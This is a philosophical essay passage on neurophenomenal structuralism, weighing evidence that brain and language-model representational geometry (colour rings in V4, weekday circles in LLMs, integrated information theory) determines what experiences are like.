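Realists who think that felt similarity is a physical relation in the brain have to say which relation it is. Lyre's answer, developed with Fink and Kob, is *neurophenomenal structuralism*, which adds to structuralism the claim that the brain mirrors the structure of experience. Seeing red resembles seeing orange, so the patterns of neural activity that accompany the two experiences should also be alike.

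Differences between patterns in the brain should correspond to differences between experiences, much as the spacing of lines on a weather map corresponds to how steeply the air pressure changes. The neurons themselves don't have to be coloured. The match need not be one-to-one, since a person who loses some neurons may go on seeing colours as before. Fink and colleagues therefore allow many neural states to correspond to one experience, as long as the mapping preserves the relations.

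### Excluding areas that only correlate

Neuroscientists look for the *neural correlates of consciousness*, the brain activity that is just enough for an experience. Much of the activity that accompanies an experience isn't its basis, and may be an earlier stage of processing, a side effect, or a coincidence in a small sample. Fink and colleagues propose a *structural similarity constraint* to distinguish the basis from this other activity, which requires the neural basis of a range of experiences to share the structure of that range.

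An invented example shows how the constraint works. Suppose area P has three groups of cells, and each colour activates only one. Its activity, written as a list of numbers, is (1, 0, 0) for red, (0, 1, 0) for orange and (0, 0, 1) for blue. Area Q has two groups of cells, with activity (2, 3) for red, (1, 4) for orange and (5, 0) for blue. The table compares the straight-line distances between these patterns with the invented similarity ratings used earlier.

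| Pair | Judged difference | Distance in P | Distance in Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Red and blue | 5 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Orange and blue | 7 | 1.4 | 5.7 |

A computer could identify the colour from either area, so both carry information about colour. But only Q has the right *representational geometry*, meaning the pattern of distances among a system's internal states. Neuroscientists often compare geometries by correlating the two sets of distances, a method called *representational similarity analysis*. Q's distances correlate with the judgements at 0.98, although three pairs are far too few for a real test. P's distances are all equal, so the constraint excludes P.

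Fink and colleagues apply this reasoning to a 2009 study by Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger, who showed people eight colours while measuring their brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The colours were equal in lightness, equally far from grey and evenly spaced around a ring. Brouwer and Heeger reduced the activity in each area to the two dimensions that accounted for most of its variation. In V4, a visual area involved in colour, the eight colours formed a closed ring in the right order. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, they did not, even though a computer could identify the colours better from activity in V1 than from activity in V4. In MT+, the patterns were scattered at random.

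Fink and colleagues conclude that V4 is the best current candidate for the basis of colour experience and that V1 probably handles an earlier stage. V4 reproduces the ring imperfectly, so they claim only that it is the best candidate available. Brouwer and Heeger later repeated the experiment with a different colour space, and V4 again matched best.

A ring of evenly spaced colours is symmetrical, so nobody could tell from the ring alone which neural pattern went with red. Structuralists also need the brain to reproduce the irregularities of colour experience.

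One such asymmetry is that people experience hue as changing faster near yellow than near green, even when the physical steps are equal. *Asymmetries in hue measured behaviorally and with visual evoked potentials* (Macyczko, Kavcar and colleagues, 2025) reports electrical responses recorded from the back of the brain while people looked at striped patterns that varied in hue. The same step in hue produced a stronger response around yellow than elsewhere, and people's contrast judgements showed the same unevenness. Responses were also stronger around yellow than around blue, so a general difference in sensitivity along the blue–yellow axis wasn't the cause. This matching asymmetry is better evidence of mirroring than a plain ring. It also suggests that early visual processing already has some of the structure of colour experience, which makes it harder to exclude early areas.

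### Objects, smells and sounds

Researchers have found similar matches for whole objects. *THINGS-data* (2023), a large dataset, compares people's judgements of how similar pictured objects are with two kinds of brain recording. In the fMRI data, the neural distances matched the judgements across large parts of the visual cortex, most strongly in the ventral temporal and lateral occipital areas. In recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, the match began within 80 to 100 milliseconds of the picture appearing in every participant and lasted at least half a second.

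According to *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* (2026), distances between neural patterns often track judged similarity in the other senses too. The evidence for smell and hearing is sometimes less direct. In *Quality space computations for consciousness* (2024), Fleming and Shea cite experiments in which people moved through a "space" of smells or sounds, and the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus used codes like those that track location in physical space. They warn that if people learn such a space for a task, the codes may reflect the task's demands and not what the smells or sounds are like.

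### Why a match is not enough

As the object study illustrates, a match doesn't single out the basis of an experience if large parts of the visual cortex match people's judgements. Stages of processing before and after that basis can have nearly the same geometry, since each passes its signals to the next. The problem is worse for simple experiences. Fink and colleagues admit that almost any area could match a sense with very little structure, such as hunger and fullness.

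The same recordings can also support opposite conclusions depending on how researchers measure distance. Suppose the activity of two cell groups is (2, 1) for red, (2, 2) for orange and (6, 3) for green. By straight-line distance, red is 1 from orange and about 4.5 from green, as a structuralist would hope. But many researchers prefer a measure that ignores the overall strength of the activity and compares only its proportions. By that measure, red and green are identical, because both have the proportions 2:1, and orange differs from both.

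Researchers also have to decide which activity to include. Standard similarity analysis includes all the activity recorded in an area, even noise and signals unrelated to colour. *The representation of object concepts across the brain* (2025) examines which of the many colour-responsive areas have the geometry of colour space, after first isolating the part of the activity that best identifies an object's colour or shape. This removes irrelevant signals, but the resulting geometry describes only the selected activity, and the rest of the brain may not make the same selection.

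Researchers must also choose how to model experience. *Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states* (2024) compared brain activity with two models of the same 16 groups of colours. One spaced the groups evenly around a circle. The other clustered them around three primary colours, because people's reports from memory clustered that way even though the colours shown did not. A brain area could match one model but not the other.

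### Does the brain use the structure?

Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, argue that researchers should also ask what the rest of the brain does with an area's activity. Scientists learn the structure of experience from reports, such as similarity ratings. If an area mirrors experience but has no influence on the ratings, the ratings are no guide to what that area mirrors. So the neural structure must shape people's reports in a way that preserves its relations. Paßler and Doerig turn this requirement into four criteria:

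- *Sensitivity*: changes in the structure must make a difference to later processing. The physical position of neurons fails this test, because moving a neuron while keeping all its connections would change nothing downstream.
- *Organization*: the difference must be systematic, so that similar states have similar effects. Paul Revere's signal, one lantern if the British came by land and two if by sea, was not organized in this way. A lantern that shone more brightly for a larger army would have been.
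- *Exploitation*: later processing must actually use the relations among the states.
- *Contextualization*: an account of what the structure represents must include the processing around it.

The exploitation criterion most directly threatens the case for V4. Suppose area Q sends its signals to area P, which keeps only the strongest and discards the rest. Q has the right geometry, but P, and every area after it, treats orange as no more similar to red than blue is. Paßler and Doerig point out that scientists have proposed such a "winner-takes-all" process for colour. If that proposal is right, V4's ring could be a structure that researchers can detect but the brain never uses.

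The last criterion creates a problem for structuralism. A simple model of colour has a red–green axis and a blue–yellow axis, and a simple model of emotion has an axis from unpleasant to pleasant and another from calm to excited. Two brain areas, one for colour and one for emotion, could therefore have the same geometry. Paßler and Doerig conclude that their connections to the rest of the brain make one a colour space and the other an emotion space, and that the two areas could swap roles if we rewired them.

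This is a reasonable solution, but it means relations among the states of one area don't determine what an experience is like. Colours and moods, unlike the imaginary glows and hums, occur in the same person, who can tell that they differ. As with sights and sounds, structuralists can appeal to relations between the two spaces or to the causes and effects of each, though the second option moves them closer to functionalism.

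### Which computations use a quality space?

Fleming and Shea ask how much of a quality space affects a single experience, and distinguish two answers. On the *instantiated relations* view, people experience only the relations among the things they are experiencing now, such as the similarity between a red chip and an orange one beside it. The rest of the space is like the marks on a thermometer, which the mercury level doesn't display. On the *whole-structure* view, the entire space contributes to every experience. Fleming and Shea compare this to the blue dot on a phone map, which represents the user's position relative to everywhere else on the map.

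Metaphysical structuralism fits the second view, at least for theorists who count possible experiences as part of the space. The first view combines easily with intrinsic qualia, because a red chip could have its own feel as well as a felt likeness to its neighbour.

The choice also matters to theories of when a sensory signal becomes conscious. *Localist* theories say that the right activity in sensory areas is enough. *Global workspace* theories say that the brain must broadcast the signal widely, and *higher-order* theories say that it must monitor or represent its own sensory states. Some workspace and higher-order theories require the brain to copy the full content of the signal. If the whole-structure view is true, these theories have a problem, because the copy would have to include the entire space, not just the current point in it. Many of them locate the copy in the prefrontal cortex,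 where the geometry stretches or shrinks depending on which features matter for the current task. "Lean" versions, on which the brain only shares the sensory signal or marks it as reliable, avoid the problem because the space can stay in the sensory areas.

Fleming and Shea suggest an experiment to choose between the views. Researchers would change the range of patterns that a sensory area can produce, for example by stopping some neurons from firing, and then artificially recreate a pattern that the area produced before. If experience depends on the whole space of possible patterns, it should differ even though the local pattern is the same. Fleming and Shea compare the change to cutting a piece out of a paper map, which leaves the rest in place. If it instead acted like cutting a piece out of a stretched rubber sheet, which moves the remaining points, a different experience would be unsurprising.

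Nobody has done this experiment, but a related finding is suggestive. When researchers repeatedly stimulated two places in the visual field together to strengthen the connections between them, people's judgements of distance changed even for untrained places.

A positive result would be hard to interpret. The altered neurons may also help produce people's reports, so a changed report could reflect a changed judgement about an unchanged experience. A negative result would be a bigger problem for structuralists. If someone could no longer see greens but said red looked just as before, a structuralist who thinks green helps make red what it is would have to say this person was mistaken.

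### "All quality is structure"

Proponents of integrated information theory also match experience to structure in the brain, but they match each experience to its own structure, which consists of causes and effects instead of patterns of activity. They summarise the theory in the slogan "all quality is structure".

Integrated information theory starts from features that its proponents think every experience must have, such as unity and structure. They translate these into requirements on a physical system, such as a network of neurons, and look for the set of units whose influence on itself is least reducible to that of its parts. Then they list what each group of units within the set specifies about the set's past and future, and how these causes and effects overlap. They claim that the resulting structure is identical to the experience. *Integrated information theory* (2026) distinguishes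 this structure from causal structure in the ordinary sense, which is the physical interactions among a system's components.

*Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* applies the method to the feeling of space. Visual space seems to consist of regions, or "spots", that contain smaller spots, lie within larger ones and overlap their neighbours. In a row of units, A to E, where neighbours influence each other in both directions, the group CDE specifies a cause and an effect over those same three units. Larger groups include smaller ones and neighbouring groups overlap, as spots do. If the connections run in one direction only, CDE specifies a cause over DE and an effect over CD. Each group then points away from itself, and the proponents think this corresponds to the feeling of time passing.

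The theory makes predictions that recordings of activity alone would not suggest. For example, damage to part of the visual cortex should warp the space around the blind area so that its edges seem to meet, and researchers are now testing this. More generally, the theory implies that changing the causal structure should change the experience even when activity and behaviour stay comparable.

Paßler and Doerig object to that implication. Adding a loop of neurons with no effect on later processing, or removing connections that are currently inactive, changes the causal structure without changing what anyone reports. So, they argue, causal structure fails the organization criterion. A proponent can reply that reports may miss some changes in experience. But a change that never affected any report could not be evidence for the theory, so tests of the theory must rely on changes that people notice.

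Signorelli, Cea and Prentner (2026), in *We need to explain subjective experience*, raise two other objections. They find the direction of explanation unclear. The theory's proponents say that experience is what truly exists, and that calling something physical means only that an observer can find it having effects and being affected. Yet they set out to explain experience in physical terms. Signorelli and colleagues also think the theory lacks a proper method for describing experience, because it relies on introspection and reasoning without the careful techniques of the phenomenological tradition.

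Hendren and colleagues partly answer each objection. They say their physical description is a translation of the features of experience, so the match between the two isn't a brute fact. They also concede that it is hard to break an experience into parts systematically, and say the theory could learn from neurophenomenology, which combines first-person description with brain science.

Neither answer helps with colour, which is the main case in dispute. Proponents infer from the success of their accounts of space, time and objects that redness has a hidden structure. This inference is weak even if those accounts succeed. Space seems to have parts and relations, so it isn't surprising that a structural theory could account for it. Defenders of intrinsic qualia can accept the account of space and deny that it extends to red.

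### What brain evidence could decide

Most of this evidence is neutral between structuralism and intrinsic qualia because both views predict it. Suppose red and orange each have a feel of their own, and these feels make the two colors similar. If the feels depend on the brain, we would naturally expect similar feels to go with similar neural states. Even a dualist can expect this if regular laws connect brains with experiences. Fink and colleagues note that people who aren't physicalists can also accept structural individuation.

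Brain recordings include more than the relations captured by similarity ratings, but the extra information may not settle whether structure determines phenomenal character. Suppose Ann's and Ben's colour spaces have exactly the same geometry, but the type of cell active when Ann sees tomatoes is the type active when Ben sees grass. Someone who thinks cell type determines the feel will conclude that their colours are inverted, while a structuralist will conclude that the same structure occurs in different cells. The recordings are the same either way, and Ann and Ben would say the same things about tomatoes.

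Some findings would favour one side. If two areas in one person had the same geometry and the same kinds of connections to the rest of the brain, but produced experiences that the person could easily tell apart, structuralists would struggle to say what the difference was. If proponents of integrated information theory derived the whole irregular space of colours from the inner structure of each colour experience, they would have explained why red is more like orange than like blue, which defenders of intrinsic qualia usually have to accept as a basic fact. Those defenders could still say that the inner structure only accompanies redness, but they would then need a reason to believe in a feel that no longer helped to explain why colours resemble one another.

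## What a machine's geometry could tell us about its experience

Neuroscientists can record only a small part of what a brain does, and those recordings are noisy. Researchers who have a language model's files can read every number inside it for any sentence they choose, and repeat the measurement exactly. In principle, they could work out its whole representational geometry. If relations fix phenomenal character, that geometry seems to be all anyone needs to say what the model's experiences would be like.

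### Whether there is experience, and what it is like

Someone could believe that a machine's geometry determines what its experiences would be like without knowing whether it has any. In the same way, an organ's pipes determine which chord a set of keys would produce, whether or not the air is on.

Geometry alone can't show that a machine has experience, since even a printed table can hold all the distances in human colour space. Existing measures of consciousness tend to have the opposite limitation. Kleiner (2024) points out that they test whether someone consciously experiences a single stimulus or quality, not what the experience is like beyond that.

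*Categorical AI phenomenology* (2026) proposes structural markers that might help with the first question too, such as how richly a system relates its possible states to one another and how that structure reorganises when the system acts. We could test the proposal by checking whether these markers occur in systems we already take to be conscious. The paper warns against choosing those systems by intuition, and suggests that for vertebrates we may be able to choose them without relying on a particular theory. But even if every vertebrate had the markers, they might come from controlling a complicated body, and engineers could build them into a machine that felt nothing.

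Chalmers has proposed a principle that would answer both questions in one special case. SelfAwarePatterns' *Chalmers' theory of consciousness* (2019) quotes it from his 1995 paper *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*. According to the *principle of organizational invariance*, two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have experiences of exactly the same quality. On this principle, replacing every neuron in a brain with a silicon chip that interacted with its neighbours in the same way would leave the experiences unchanged. A defender of intrinsic qualia can accept this as a law of nature. But the principle applies only to functional duplicates, and no language model has the organisation of a human brain.

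### Three networks that behave alike

Suppose each internal state of a small network called A is a pair of numbers, which we can draw as an arrow on a page. Red, orange and blue patches produce arrows at 0, 30 and 120 degrees. Researchers often measure the similarity of two states by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows in opposite directions.

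Network B is the same as network A except that every arrow is rotated by 90 degrees. Network C has the same arrows as A, but with the second number of each doubled.

| Network | Red | Orange | Blue | Cosine, red–orange | Cosine, orange–blue | Cosine, red–blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0.87, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0.87 | 0 | −0.5 |
| B | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.87, −0.5) | 0.87 | 0 | −0.5 |
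| C | (1, 0) | (0.87, 1) | (−0.5, 1.73) | 0.65 | 0.54 | −0.28 |

Rotating all the arrows together by any amount leaves the angles between them unchanged, so A and B have the same cosines. The networks can also behave identically. Suppose the next layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. With weights of 1 and 0, network A gets 1, 0.87 and −0.5 for the three colours. If we rotate the weights by 90 degrees as well, they become 0 and 1, and B gets the same three results.

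The three cosines are all different, so only one way of matching A's states with B's preserves them. Structuralists conclude that if A and B have experiences, and if these cosines belong to the structure of those experiences, then red, orange and blue are each the same for A as for B. However, three colours are far too few to determine what any of them is like.

Defenders of intrinsic qualia conclude only that the same similarities hold in both networks. The pair (−0.5, 0.87) represents blue in A and orange in B. If these numbers determined the feel, orange would feel to B as blue feels to A. Few defenders would say they do, since the numbers only describe a physical state, but defenders can say that something about the physical states might make the feels differ.

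Network C also gives the same results as A if we halve the weight on its second number. But its cosines are different, and orange is almost as similar to blue as to red. So structuralists must accept either that C's colours would be unlike A's, although the two networks never behave differently, or that cosines were not the right relations to measure. In the second case, they could measure similarity by how later layers treat the states, which would make all three networks alike. That fits Paßler and Doerig's requirement that later processing must use a structure, but it would mean that the geometry of one layer doesn't determine what an experience is like.

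### Models that rate colours as people do

In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) asked two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate the similarity of the 93 colours that human participants had rated. They gave the models each colour as a HEX code, which specifies amounts of red, green and blue (FF0000 is pure red). They then matched the models' colours with those of people with typical vision without using the colours' names. They did the same for LAB, a standard colour space in which distances roughly match how different two colours look to people, and for RGB, which uses the plain amounts of red, green and blue.

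| Compared with people | Correlation of ratings | Colours matched correctly, out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5 |
| Chance | – | 1 |

LAB, a standard colour formula, correlates with human ratings better than GPT-3.5 does but is worse at matching individual colours, so GPT-4's success probably doesn't come from applying such a formula. GPT-4 matched 91 per cent of the colours, against 51 per cent when the same team compared two groups of people. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the GPT-4 study averaged the ratings of all 426 people with typical vision, which removes more noise than averaging a smaller group. A version of GPT-4 that received coloured patches instead of codes did slightly less well.

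The study compared answers, so it is weak evidence about the models' internal states. People's ratings are evidence about the structure of their experience only because we already assume that they experience the colours. GPT-4 could have learned from people's writing which colours they find alike. Someone blind from birth who had studied enough tables of colours might also produce the right ratings, but we wouldn't conclude that they knew what red looks like.

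### A ring of hues or a ring of weekdays

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used a second network to rewrite each of a language model's internal states as a sum of a few patterns from a large stock. They grouped patterns that point in similar directions and examined the shape of the states in each group. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two small language models, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, and so did the months.

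A circle is useful for calendar arithmetic. Seven evenly spaced days are about 51 degrees apart, so going two days on from Saturday means turning about 103 degrees, past Sunday to Monday. Engels and colleagues altered the states on these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and found evidence that the models use them to answer calendar questions.

These rings may come from a simple feature of text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that a program assigns to words according to which other words occur near them. Suppose that how often two months occur together, allowing for how common each name is, depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues prove that the main two dimensions of the embeddings then place month number j at

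(a cos(2πj/12), a sin(2πj/12))

where a is the size of the circle. Embeddings trained on Wikipedia show this pattern, and so do large language models. The circle can even survive if researchers remove every sentence that mentions two months, because many other words, presumably including "snow" and "harvest", also vary with the time of year.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the explanation beyond calendars to other kinds of symmetry and use it to explain why language models arrange celestial objects on a sphere. Karkada and colleagues also cite findings that models arrange the hues of the colour wheel in a circle. If text explains that circle too, it may be a copy of the human one, passed on by people who wrote about colours they had seen. A structuralist may not care where a structure came from, but the circle would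 still be poor evidence that the model has experiences, because the text would produce it whether or not the model had any.

If both hues and weekdays form rings, structuralists need to say why thinking of Tuesday wouldn't feel to the model like seeing yellow. One difference is that there are shades between red and orange but no day between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues reported that the weekday circle represents time continuously, with "early" and "late" moving a day towards its neighbours. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and found that the states behave more like seven separate places that happen to lie on a circle.

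Pushing an early internal state around the circle in equal steps hardly changed the model's output near each day but changed it quickly between days. Stating one of 22 different hours moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are between 44 and 60 degrees apart. Moving the state along the circle had almost no effect on the model's predicted hour for a train, whereas moving it in a different direction shifted the prediction by an hour or two. In ordinary text, the states clustered around the seven days, with very few in between.

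Researchers could try the same test on a model's ring of hues, checking whether the regions between the colours it has names for stand for intermediate shades. But continuity would not be enough to make it a ring of hues, since compass directions and hours of the day also form continuous circles. A structuralist would next look for the irregularities of human colour, such as the lightness of vivid yellow, and examine what activates the ring and what the ring affects. In a model that accepts pictures, for instance, a ring of hues should respond to the colours in them.

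These facts could show that the ring is *about* hues, but not that having it would feel like seeing them. A person with their eyes shut can think about purple lying between red and blue, and a person blind from birth can know that it does. Thinking about how colours are related is a different experience from seeing them, so structuralists must explain the difference by further relations. They could point out that seen colours fill regions of a visual field and change as the eyes move. A model that only processes text has nothing obviously like this, so structuralists can deny that its colour states would feel like seeing, even if the model were conscious.

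### Pointing without a shared language of experience

Researchers who study people can explain which relation they mean by pointing. They hold up a red chip and an orange chip and say that "similar" means the likeness the participant notices. Kleiner argues that this doesn't work for systems unlike us. In an example he borrows from Wittgenstein, someone points at a sample and says "that is called sepia". The gesture helps only a listener who already knows that the speaker is explaining a colour word. Other organisms may have no suitable language, and Kleiner holds that language models don't use language as we do. We can then specify the structure of their experience only in the abstract, which leaves us with Newman's problem in full.

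Kleiner says little about how models' use of language differs from ours, and in many ways it is similar. A model that accepts pictures can call a tomato red, but this doesn't show that it shares our words for experiences. When another person agrees that two colour chips look alike, we take them to be reporting an experience because they have eyes and a brain like ours. A model that gives the same answer may be using "look alike" only to describe the chips.

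Kleiner's own solution to Newman's problem, which links each relation to changes in experience, doesn't require pointing. It is an advance because it gives a claim about a machine's experience a definite meaning. To check the claim, though, researchers would have to alter the machine's states and find out whether its experience had changed. They can ask people this, but before relying on a machine's answers they would need to know whether it had any experience and whether its answers were reports of it.

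Chalmers raised a related difficulty in a 2023 talk, which Kleiner reports. He asked how to translate the mathematical structure that integrated information theory assigns to a system into a description of what the system's experience is like. He called this the theory's *Rosetta Stone problem*, after the stone whose Greek text helped scholars decipher the same decree in hieroglyphs. For a machine, the theory would provide the structure without the translation. Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen had already remarked in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function* (2021) that it isn't obvious how such a structure determines a state of consciousness, and that there may be more to consciousness than its mathematical structure.

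Human reports might help us interpret a machine's geometry. Researchers can describe the structure of someone's colour experience and ask which colour they are seeing, and so build a dictionary that pairs places in the structure with experiences. If a machine's colour space lined up with the human one in only one way, they could look up the human experience paired with each of its states. This would tell us what the machine's experiences were like only if the same structure always comes with the same experience, which defenders of intrinsic qualia deny. Structuralists accept this, but their dictionary would have no entries for structures that people lack. The internal states of a model like Llama-3.1-8B have thousands of dimensions, and much of their geometry may correspond to nothing in human experience.

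Proponents of integrated information theory have begun to match kinds of experience to kinds of structure, starting by examining their own experience. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* covers space and time, and pairs the experience of objects with tree-like networks. It also conjectures that colours and timbres correspond to small, densely connected groups of units, but describes this part as a proof of concept. The theory therefore has a fairly detailed account of space but almost none of red.

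### Roles and what fills them

Researchers in *interpretability*, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute, find out what a state responds to and what happens when they alter it. Gupta and colleagues did both with the weekday states. These are facts about the roles that states play, so by Lewis's argument about matter, even a complete dictionary of them would leave unknown any intrinsic properties that fill those roles.

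Electrodes and scanners detect only causes and effects in neurons, just as our instruments do in machines, so machines are no more hidden from science than brains are. But a person who knows what their own brain states are like must extrapolate much further to a computer chip than to another person's brain, which is made in nearly the same way as their own.

Chips also make it less clear which physical states we should be comparing. A neuron can signal a stronger stimulus by firing faster, so similar strengths produce physically similar activity. A chip stores numbers as strings of binary digits. With three digits, 3 is 011 and 4 is 100, so these neighbouring numbers differ in every digit. The number 7 is 111, which differs from 3 in only one digit, although 7 is further from 3 than 4 is. Real models use a more complicated format, but the physical states of their memory still don't have the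 same geometry as the numbers they stand for. The cosines of network A are relations among numbers, so someone who thinks the physical states matter can't assume that these cosines give the relevant structure.

### What each view would still have to know

For structuralists, the *right* structure would determine everything about what a machine's experiences were like. To find it, they would have to decide whether the relevant relations hold among the numbers or the physical states, and within one layer or across the whole network. Networks A and C show that the choice of measure also matters. If a quality depends on the whole space of possible experiences, further training that changed only how a model handled sounds could change what red was like for it.

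Russellian monists would need to know how quiddities combine. They can't easily argue that silicon has the wrong ingredients, since brains and chips consist of the same kinds of particles, which presumably have the same quiddities and are just arranged differently. Networks A and B would store different digits even on identical chips, so without a theory of combination, Russellian monists can't tell whether the two have the same experiences. The principle of organizational invariance wouldn't always help them. If we had turned the arrows by 45 degrees instead of 90, the units would have interacted differently, so the networks would not have had the same fine-grained organisation.

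Proponents of integrated information theory would examine the chip rather than the cosines, because they think experience depends on how the parts of the hardware can affect one another. The same program might therefore come with different experiences, or none, on differently built chips, while switching programs on one chip might make little difference. Proponents generally think that conventional computers lack the large, unified structure that consciousness like ours requires, whatever program they run. To apply the theory to a particular machine, they would need a causal map of its hardware. Hendren and colleagues say that the theory can guide inferences about artificial systems, but that confidence in it has to come from tests on people, who can confirm its verdicts in a way that artificial systems can't.

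Illusionists would ask instead whether the machine tends to judge that its states have intrinsic, indescribable qualities, and what produces that judgement. The geometry could be part of what produces it. Language models are poor subjects for this question, because they learn from text in which people often make such claims. A model that writes that the redness of red is beyond words may only be imitating that text.

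*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) suggests avoiding this problem by designing environments in which AI agents start with minimal prior language and learn to communicate by exchanging tokens while working on tasks. Any structure that appears can't come from human writing. The question is whether the agents could invent a word for "consciousness". The paper was inspired by Todd Moody's argument that a civilisation of zombies would never originate the concept of conscious experience, because the concept would have nothing to refer to.

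Illusionists have to reject Moody's argument, since they think humans came up with the concept without having what it seems to describe. If the agents invented such a word, illusionists could say the same illusion had arisen in machines, while realists might take the word as evidence of experience. Both would first have to work out what the word meant without sharing a language with the agents.
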